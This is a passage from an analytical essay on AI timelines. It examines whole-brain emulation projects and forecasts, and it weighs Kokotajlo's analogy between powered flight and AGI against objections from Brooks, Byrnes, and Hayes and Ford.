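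So the lifelike walk came from the trained software, not the connectome. The brain model did link taste to feeding and dust to cleaning, but Shiu's group had already tested those links without a body, and those tests are better evidence than the video.

Researchers at the University of Washington answered with a deliberately absurd experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They put the worm's connectome into a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial network to connect the two. The simulated fly walked even though worms have no legs, so a realistic gait is weak evidence that the brain model behind it is correct.

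The reviewers mostly agreed, but pointed out that the researchers had not tried a shuffled or random network in place of the worm's. One noted that worms also move rhythmically, so their wiring might have helped. The experiment also differs from Eon's system, in which the team set the links between brain and body by hand. Hobbyists have since made a similar point by accident. *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (Pinheiro, 2026) describes programmers who connected models of the fly's brain to video games and trading bots.

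Eon's fly falls short of the field's standards for a full emulation. Schons would require at least a wiring diagram, hormones and some cells other than neurons, accurate activity, and connections that change with experience. No existing model of an animal has all of these.

### The mouse, and simulations of nobody in particular

Researchers in the MICrONS project recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex, then scanned a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contained about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025, people had proofread about 1,700 of the neurons' output fibres. Because the activity and the wiring come from one animal, researchers can look for rules that predict a cell's behaviour from its structure. Another group is doing the same with a larval zebrafish.

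An emulated mouse would depend on such rules because nobody expects to record activity throughout a mouse's brain. Microscopes can pick out single active cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres.

Other models learn from recordings of brain activity and don't use the wiring. In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues trained a network on recordings from mice watching films, and it could predict how individual cells would respond to new films. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a more ambitious plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Such models could be valuable in medicine, but like the language model trained on a diary, they learn to reproduce outputs without copying the causes.

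Some simulations have as many neurons as a human brain but don't reproduce its wiring. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China described one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It used 14,012 graphics processors and ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The group estimated the connections from brain scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide. Each cube contains about two million neurons on average, and the scans can't show which of them connects to which, so the simulation couldn't contain anyone's memories.

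Researchers have argued for years about what such simulations are worth. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* reports that in 2009, when IBM's Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of a cat's brain, his rival Henry Markram sent an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer. Markram thought IBM's simulated neurons were far too simple. His own simulated neurons were much more detailed, but he didn't have a real animal's wiring either.

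### The Human Brain Project

Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland in 2005 to simulate pieces of rat brain. In a 2009 lecture, he promised a simulated human brain within ten years. In his Scientific American article *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, he compared the planned machine to a flight simulator and suggested that digital brains might be ready by 2020. The European Union adopted the idea and launched the Human Brain Project in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion.

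In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's aims and management. The project's leaders reorganised it and put more emphasis on shared tools. By the time it ended in 2023, it had produced detailed brain atlases, a computing platform for neuroscientists, and neuromorphic chips, but not a simulated human brain. Schons's guide similarly concludes that the tools were useful but the project missed several of its goals.

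Blue Brain's largest recent model, from 2024, had 4.2 million neurons, about a twenty-thousandth of the number in a human brain. With no connectome to copy, the team placed realistic cells in a virtual block of rat cortex, connected them wherever their branches came close, and removed connections until the density looked right. The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this makes a brain that is only statistically realistic. The model's activity resembled recordings from live animals, but quite different settings of the cells and synapses can produce the same activity, so the match doesn't show that the team found the right settings.

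### When could it happen?

Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that engineers could achieve emulation by extending existing technology, whereas AI seemed to depend on insights that nobody could schedule. They expected human emulation to be possible before mid-century, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier, provided that models of neurons' electrical behaviour captured enough detail. They expected the main obstacles to be computing power and funding for large scanning facilities. Computing power and funding have since improved greatly, but emulation of the worm still lacks data about its cells. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) came closer to identifying this obstacle, because it listed tiny probes for gathering data inside living brains among the most uncertain requirements.

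Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the roadmap into a probability forecast. An emulation has to wait for whichever requirement takes longest:

arrival = latest of (affordable computing, scanning, neuroscience).

Emulation needs all three requirements, which pushes the date back. If each had an independent 50% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all three by then would be 0.5³, or 12.5%. Sandberg picked dates for them at random from ranges he thought plausible, and repeated this 100,000 times. In the runs where emulation arrived, the median date was 2064, and half the dates fell between 2053 and 2080.

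Computing was the last requirement to arrive in 56% of the runs, and neuroscience in 35%. With different data on computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51%. Sandberg admits that the results mostly combine his own guesses, but the model shows why it matters which requirement comes last. If it is computing, people will have plenty of warning, because animals will be emulated before humans. A breakthrough in neuroscience, however, could follow decades of apparent failure, by which time computers would already be fast enough to run a great many copies of an emulated brain.

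The economist Robin Hanson argued in *The Age of Em* (2016) that emulations could well arrive before any other AGI. He compared emulation to moving an old program to a new computer. Programmers don't have to rewrite the program if they can make the new computer imitate the old one, and for that they need to understand the old computer but not the program. Hanson had also asked AI researchers how far their own fields had come towards human ability in 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10%, which implies 200 to 400 years for the whole distance. He guessed that emulation would take about a century, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*

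AI has since progressed far faster than those answers implied. The comparison with old software is still a good one, but it shows that emulating a brain is difficult because nobody has a description of the neuron like the manual engineers usually have when they emulate an old computer.

Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion in *Superintelligence* (2014). Emulation needs several demanding technologies that don't exist yet, so it can't arrive very soon or by surprise, whereas AI might need only an idea that somebody could have at any time. The 2008 roadmap had treated AI's dependence on new ideas as a reason to prefer emulation, but Bostrom saw that this dependence also allowed AI to come first.

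Recent forecasts are optimistic about small animals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for low hundreds of millions of dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* forecasts a small animal in the next several years and perhaps a human in our lifetime. Schons, who found the idea absurd in 2023, now thinks a human emulation is likely in the next few decades. These forecasters know the technology well, but many also work on emulation and hope to attract money and people to it.

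Others expect a longer wait. As of September 2025, the median forecast for a full human emulation on the forecasting site Metaculus was March 2073. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a post by djbinder, puts the earliest plausible date in the mid-2040s, partly because even fully automated laboratories would have to preserve, slice, stain and photograph real tissue. The chemistry alone takes several weeks, and the scanning time depends on how many microscopes are available. At recent speeds, scanning one human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes.

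### What an emulation date says about AGI

A faithful emulation of a human brain could do the intellectual work that people do, so it would be an AGI. AGI can't arrive later than its first example, which means that

chance of AGI by a given year ≥ chance of human emulation by that year.

Sandberg's forecast therefore gives a minimum chance of AGI by a given date. Computers never became fast enough in about 20% of his runs, and half of the remaining runs succeeded by 2064. The chance of AGI by 2064 is then at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It could be much higher, because AGI could come much earlier by another route. People who extrapolate from AI's measured progress expect AGI decades sooner, so this minimum adds nothing to their forecasts. As of September 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave emulation only a 1.3% chance of being the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence.

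Even using emulation to set a latest date for AGI can be circular. If someone expects emulation in 2045 because they think AGI will have solved the neuroscience by then, they can't use that date to predict AGI.

Work on emulation could still make AGI arrive sooner. Bostrom thought engineers might use what they learned about parts of the brain to build AI long before anybody finished copying a whole one. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving anywhere from 5 to 95% of the problems in emulation would speed up AI without producing an emulation. For example, researchers studying the cortex in detail might discover the learning rule that lets children learn language from so few words. Engineers could then use that rule in an ordinary artificial network without copying the rest of the brain.

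Connectomes could help researchers build better AI, but there is little sign of this yet. No leading AI model is known to use anything learned from one. So far, AI has helped brain mapping more than the reverse. Tracing a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on zebrafish, partly because AI software now does most of the tracing.

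## What the history of flight can show about AI timelines

Forecasters can't use a number taken from the brain to work out how long engineers will need once they have enough computing power. They might be able to estimate this from history if engineers have been in a similar position before. In a 2021 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo uses the aeroplane as a precedent and makes two arguments. The first is that a machine tends to arrive soon after engineers have as much of the key resource as the animal has. The second, which could be right even if the first is wrong, is that people who list the brain's unexplained properties haven't given any reason to expect a delay.

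### The argument from engines

Kokotajlo sets out the first argument as a forecast that somebody could have made in the late 1800s, beside the matching forecast about AI.

| Step | Flight | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Birds are winged animals that push themselves through the air, so winged machines should be able to fly | Brains are huge neural networks, so huge artificial ones should be able to think |
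| Key variables | Engine power and engine weight | Network size and training time |
| Threshold | Engines match bird muscle in power for their weight | Computers can train a brain-sized network for a human lifetime |
| Remaining work | A few years | A few years |

A sceptic in the essay objects to the second step, saying that nobody knows what the key variables are. A sceptic of flight in the 1890s could likewise have said that nobody knew how birds soared without flapping or how they steered.

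Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key variable before he looked up any engines. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for more engines, but Nanjajjar couldn't find the power or weight of many of them. Most of the steam figures give the weight of a whole locomotive, and the engine might make up half of that. The figure for muscle comes from one species of bird. Kokotajlo thinks these problems don't matter much, because the graph would look about the same if bird muscle were twice or half as powerful.

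We can check this roughly against other records. Octave Chanute gave figures for engines of about 1886 and 1901 when he introduced Wilbur Wright's lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*. *1903 Engine* gives the figure for the Wrights' engine, and Google Arts & Culture gives the figure for the engine of their rival Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution.

| Engine | Pounds per horsepower | Watts per kilogram |
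|---|---|---|
| Locomotive, about 1886 | 200 | 8 |
| Marine steam engine, about 1886 | 60 | 27 |
| Gas engines, by 1901 | 12.5 to 15 | 110 to 130 |
| Light steam engines, by 1901 | 10 | 160 |
| The Wrights' engine, 1903 | 15 | 110 |
| Langley's engine, 1903 | 2.4 | 690 |

Physiologists' figures for bird flight muscle run from about 100 watts per kilogram in steady flight to about 400 in a steep take-off. The Wrights' engine was therefore near the bottom of the range. By Chanute's figures, the lightest steam engines improved sixfold in 15 years. At that rate, a fourfold uncertainty about the threshold moves the date by

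15 × ln 4 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 12 years.

So the match between engines and muscle is good to about a decade, which is all that Kokotajlo claims for it.

Powered flight also required a light engine. The Wrights had planned for their aircraft to weigh 750 to 800 pounds in total with the operator aboard. Their first flight used about 12 horsepower, and a marine engine of 1886 with that much power would have weighed 720 pounds.

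### Brooks's reply: control was missing

In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks writes that people kept telling him experts who doubt AGI may be as wrong as Lord Kelvin, who called heavier-than-air flight impossible less than a decade before the Wrights flew. Brooks replies that Kelvin was probably discouraged by the many machines that had failed despite seeming to have enough lift and power. Those machines lacked control, and the Wrights succeeded because they worked on it.

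Wilbur Wright held much the same view in 1901. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments* he pointed to an 8,000-pound machine, evidently the one the inventor Hiram Maxim built in the 1890s, which had already lifted itself off the ground. According to Wilbur, it failed because nobody could balance or steer it.

Leonard Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design*, quotes Wilbur as saying in the same lecture that several builders had made motors of nine pounds per horsepower, half the weight he thought necessary. The brothers therefore worked on control first, starting in 1899, and put off the engine until just before Christmas 1902. They had one running about two months later.

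Langley's engine was about six times as powerful for its weight as the Wrights' engine, though Hobbs warns that engine weights of the time sometimes included accessories and sometimes didn't. Langley's last attempt failed on 8 December 1903, nine days before the Wrights succeeded, and his assistant Charles Manly nearly drowned. According to Monash University, Langley had spent too much time on propulsion and too little on the extra stresses on the aircraft. This supports Brooks's view that power was not enough, but suggests that a weak frame could also make a machine fail.

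Kokotajlo can accept all this, since he thinks insight determined who flew first but not in which decade. The history fits this fairly well. The Wrights, two bicycle makers, took about four years to learn enough about control, whereas engine builders had needed most of a century to make engines light enough. If the Wrights had never tried, someone else would probably have flown soon. Alberto Santos-Dumont took off in Paris in 1906 with about 50 horsepower and much poorer control than the Wrights had. But his flight isn't independent evidence, because Chanute had already told French enthusiasts about the Wrights' gliders.

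Kokotajlo also argues that extra power makes the remaining problems easier. He wrote that even a crude design would fly with engines 100 times as powerful for their weight. As an example, he imagined a U-shaped craft with rotors on its tips and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity doesn't stabilise such a craft, and said the mistake made him take the possibility of missing insights somewhat more seriously. More power would have helped with many problems, but not necessarily with the one Brooks thinks was decisive.

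An aircraft's power source can have a lower power-to-weight ratio than bird muscle. People have flown under their own power since 1961, and Brooks notes that in 1988 a cyclist pedalled an aircraft 72 miles from Crete to Santorini. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle has about a tenth of the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. Better materials and more knowledge of aerodynamics therefore let designers build aircraft that could fly with a tenth of the supposed threshold. Bird muscle happened to match the ratio people needed with what they knew in 1903.

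### One case

It is easy to choose the right variable after the machine works. Kokotajlo counts his guess about engines as a successful prediction, but he already knew how aeroplanes fly when he made it. Chanute's introduction is better evidence that people could name this variable in advance. He reported in 1901 that engineers who looked into flight soon decided the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. The subscriber who wrote to Scientific American in 1853 had also wanted to measure a bird's power against its weight. By 1901, however, Wilbur was naming a different variable.

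A single case can't support much of a rule. Suppose an optimist thinks machines follow within a decade of the threshold 80% of the time, and a pessimist thinks they do so 30% of the time. If we start with even odds on who is right, one success raises the optimist's chances to

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) ≈ 73%.

Three successes would raise them to 95%. Even 73% is too generous if we picked flight because it was a famous success.

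The threshold for AI is also harder to define than the one for flight, and Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" vague. If only the number of operations matters, training runs passed the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human lifetime around the start of 2022, and the "few years" are nearly over. If the network must also have as many parameters as a brain has synapses (at least 10¹⁴), nobody has reported a leading model that large, and the few years haven't started.

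### When a missing property is evidence

The second argument concerns a common reason for expecting AGI to take a long time, which is that the brain has some property that seems important, took ages to evolve, and is something engineers don't know how to reproduce. People have cited the brain's chemistry, its learning rules and its ability to recover from damage.

Kokotajlo thinks the human brain would look the same even if AGI needed only a simple network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long. Evolution couldn't have used that design. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal, and a childhood ten times as long would expose children to predators for longer. Evolution was already testing millions of animals in every generation, so it could find clever shortcuts without extra resources. It also had to build in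 instincts so that animals would use their intelligence to reproduce.

We should therefore expect to find an intricate and puzzling brain whether AGI is near or far. In terms of probability,

new odds that AGI is near = old odds × (chance of such a brain if AGI is near ÷ chance if it is far).

If both chances are close to 1, the odds hardly change. The argument removes one reason for thinking AGI is far off, but it doesn't show that AGI is near.

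A sceptic who cites a property of the brain as a reason to doubt short AGI timelines has to show that AGI probably needs that property, and that engineers won't get it fairly soon after they have enough computation. Aircraft didn't need a bird's energy efficiency. They did need to be controllable, but the Wrights worked out how to control them within a few years.

Brooks could answer that AI has many more gaps than the aeroplane did. He thinks AGI researchers are missing not one thing like control but "at least a hundred such things". Even if each is very likely to be unnecessary or easy, the chances add up. With 100 properties, each having an independent 2% chance of being both necessary and hard, the chance that at least one of them causes a long delay is

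1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

This is the most persuasive version of the argument from missing properties, but it assumes independence. Language models acquired translation, arithmetic and programming from much the same training, so one general method can fill many gaps at once. The argument also depends on the 2% figure, which nobody can measure, and at 0.2% the chance falls to 18%.

### Data efficiency

People need much less text than a language model to learn a language. Kokotajlo thinks this alone is poor evidence that AGI will take longer to arrive. A person who learned as inefficiently as a model would be severely disabled, but aeroplanes fly even though a bird that used energy as inefficiently as they do would soon die.

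Kokotajlo then built a stronger version of the argument, partly from Cotra's work. AI can get plenty of data for driving lorries or answering calls, but doing only those jobs wouldn't transform the world. Managing a company, leading an army, designing new chips and writing papers on AI theory offer far fewer examples to learn from. A slow learner would make damaging mistakes, and by the time it had learned the job, the job would have changed. Researchers had also been trying to improve data efficiency for decades, and making networks larger improved it too slowly. Kokotajlo called this a good argument but didn't accept it. He hadn't checked its premises, and he suspected that in 1895 someone could have argued just as plausibly that energy efficiency or flight control would delay the aeroplane.

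Models have since done some very difficult research without learning as efficiently as people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the motion of fluids, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, about prime numbers, in the proof checker Lean. But mathematics suits models that need a lot of data unusually well, because a computer can check a proof. A model can attempt millions of problems and learn from which attempts succeed, while nobody can run a company a million times to see what works. These results are therefore much stronger evidence against the need for human data efficiency in theoretical research than in management or war.

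Some of the gap may also come from how we count data. By a common estimate, each eye sends the brain about 10⁷ bits per second, so a person receives around 10¹⁶ bits in 10⁹ seconds. Google's PaLM trained on 780 billion tokens, which at 16 bits each is about 10¹³ bits, or roughly a thousandth as much. But people born blind also learn to speak and reason, so images can't be the main reason children need so few words.

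### Learning on the job

Brooks describes two jobs that an AGI should be able to do as well as a person. One is to plan a hospital's dialysis ward as if there were no earlier wards to learn from. The other is to control a robot that looks after an old man at home for ten or twenty years. As he begins to lose words, the robot has to learn his own ways of talking around them, which it couldn't learn from a large collection of other people's speech.

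A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use. It can keep notes and reread them, and its developer can train it again later. Copies can also share what they learn. If 10,000 care robots each work for a day, together they gain

10,000 ÷ 365 ≈ 27 years

of experience. A robot that learns much more slowly than a nurse could therefore still become good at lifting people safely. Sharing won't help with one man's speech, though, because only one robot hears it.

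Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, considers this kind of learning essential and doubts that today's language models will acquire it by getting larger. People invented language, science and technology without examples to copy, whereas language models start from what people have already written. Byrnes expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm more like the brain's. He doesn't think engineers have to understand the whole brain first, because a learning algorithm can be much simpler than what it learns. Byrnes is claiming that this kind of learning is necessary, so his argument meets Kokotajlo's first requirement. The recent mathematical results are some evidence against his view, because nobody had written those proofs before, but proving a theorem is a narrower task than building a new science over decades. His view doesn't imply that AGI is far off, because somebody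 could find the algorithm at any time.

### Visual perception

The mathematical results contrast oddly with how models handle simple pictures. Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. For one, a model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. For another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

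The best five models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into families of four similar ones and scored the models on whether they succeeded consistently within a family. The average for the best five fell to 85.8%. This is less alarming than it looks. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get four answers in a row right only

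0.97⁴ ≈ 89%

of the time. Most of the fall is therefore what a small error rate produces when a test requires several correct answers. Weaker models were far less reliable, and the gap between getting at least one answer in a family right and getting them all right reached 80 percentage points.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) found a similar pattern on 387 visual tasks. It compared models answering directly with the same models in an agent loop, which lets a model take several steps before it answers. The table gives the number of errors, pooled over four pairs.

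| Error | Direct | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified an object, person or role | 181 | 147 |
| Misjudged size, distance or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Misread which way something faces | 117 | 93 |
| Took an overlap in the picture for alignment in space | 102 | 101 |

The loop reduced most kinds of error by about a fifth, but made almost no difference to the last.

Good vision is clearly necessary for a robot that helps a frail man out of bed. It is probably also necessary for AGI, since a lot of intellectual work involves plans, scans and diagrams, though a model could transform mathematics or software without it. The evidence that vision will be hard to achieve is weaker. If more thinking doesn't help, the problem may be how models take in an image, which better training might fix. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions partly because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising,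 so their test isn't a random sample of ordinary tasks. The best models still answered nearly all the questions.

### Did imitating people misdirect AI?

Sceptics like Brooks and Byrnes want AI researchers to learn more from people, but Hayes and Ford's 1995 paper *Turing Test Considered Harmful* argued that researchers had imitated people too much. In the usual version of the Turing test, a judge types messages to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hayes and Ford thought this rewarded trickery. The winner of one contest deliberately mistyped words and then corrected them at human speed. The test also gave no credit for partial success, and it led people to dismiss useful programs that weren't humanlike.

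They compared the Turing test to early attempts at flight, when inventors put beaks on their machines and tried to make the wings flap. In their account, progress came once engineers gave up imitation and set practical goals, as the Wrights did by treating power, lift and control as separate problems. Even now, no aircraft could pass a Turing test for flight, because none can land on a branch. Ford made the same comparison in a later talk, according to a summary published by Auburn University, and said that the Wrights had asked about lift, stability and turning instead of feathers.

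But planes kept wings. Lilienthal got his curved wing from birds while most experimenters were still using flat ones, although Hayes and Ford say that nobody discovered the aerofoil, the shape of a wing's cross-section, in nature. Neural networks may be AI's equivalent of the wing, since they too survived after engineers dropped most of the biological detail. Hayes and Ford concede that copying made sense while people knew almost nothing about flight, because it was a way to find out which parts mattered.

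Their comparison also mixes imitating a mechanism with imitating behaviour. Feathers and flapping are part of how a bird flies, while the Turing test concerns only how a machine behaves. Engineers have since made great progress by imitating behaviour while copying little of the brain's mechanism. Language models, for example, start by learning to predict what people will write next.

Hayes and Ford also correctly predicted that a collection of AI techniques would be superhumanly good in some ways and "curiously inept in others". That fairly describes models that can prove famous theorems but miscount mugs. They didn't consider this unevenness a failure, and an engineer who only needed the proofs wouldn't either.

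Brooks takes a middle position. He accepts that AGI may work quite differently from people, but argues that people are the only example of general intelligence we have, and that engineers still learn from birds. He credits the small upturned wingtips on many airliners to the study of flying animals. He also points out that aeroplanes never gave people birds' ability to take off from the ground and perch in a tree.

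### Is flight typical?

Kokotajlo wanted to know whether other machines modelled on living things followed the same pattern, because that would make flight much stronger evidence. Most of the inventions examined so far don't test this, because engineers didn't have to match any quantity in burrs, shark skin or termite mounds for Velcro, riblets or the Eastgate Centre to work. William Hedley measured a threshold for locomotives, but it was the grip of iron wheels rather than a property of horses. A few cases do have a biological quantity that could have served as a threshold.

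| Case | Quantity to match | When machines matched it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | Muscle's power for its weight | Around 1900 | Flight in 1903 |
| Heart pump | Blood moved per minute | 1950s, outside the body | Decades before patients could live for years with an implant |
| Cochlear implant | The ear's 50 to 100 independent channels | Not yet | Patients understand speech with 8 to 20 |
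| Emulated worm | Computing power to run 302 simple neurons | 1980s | Still no convincing emulation |
| Human-level AI | Moravec's 10¹³ operations per second | By 2002 | No AGI by 2026 |

Only flight fits the pattern well. Heart pumps had to run for years without causing clots or wearing out. Worm researchers lacked measurements of living cells. The cochlear implant came early because patients could manage with much less than the ear provides. The AI row tests Moravec's threshold, which leaves out training, so it doesn't count directly against Kokotajlo's. Five cases are too few to give a success rate, and they aren't a random sample, but they don't support the idea that flight was typical.

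A supporter of the argument can explain each failure by saying that the forecaster picked the wrong quantity. That may be true, but the rule is still hard to use, because people often learn which quantity mattered only when the machine works. AI researchers have one advantage over Langley. His aircraft crashed into the river despite its much better engine, whereas larger training runs have produced better models for years, even though none of them has amounted to AGI. That record is better evidence that computation matters than the events of 1903.
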